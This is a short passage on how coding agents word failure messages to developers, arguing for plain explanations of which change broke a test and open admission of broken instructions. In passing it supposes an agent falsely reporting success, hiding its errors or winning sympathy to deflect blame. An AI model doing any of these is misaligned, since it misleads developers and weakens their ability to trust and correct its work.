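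Better failure messages could prevent some of the anger, while apologies that only deflect the problem may add to it. When a coding agent breaks a test, it could explain which change caused the failure, whether it has undone that change, and what it will try next. The developer can act on this information, and the agent doesn't have to seem sorry. If the agent also broke an instruction, it should say so, even though this gives the developer a reason to blame it. A false report of success would probably make her angrier once she found out.

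Companies could test such messages by showing users the same failure with different explanations and comparing their responses. They should also check whether users still understand what the agent is and notice its mistakes, because a message that reduces insults by making people feel sorry for the agent, or by hiding its errors, would leave users worse off.
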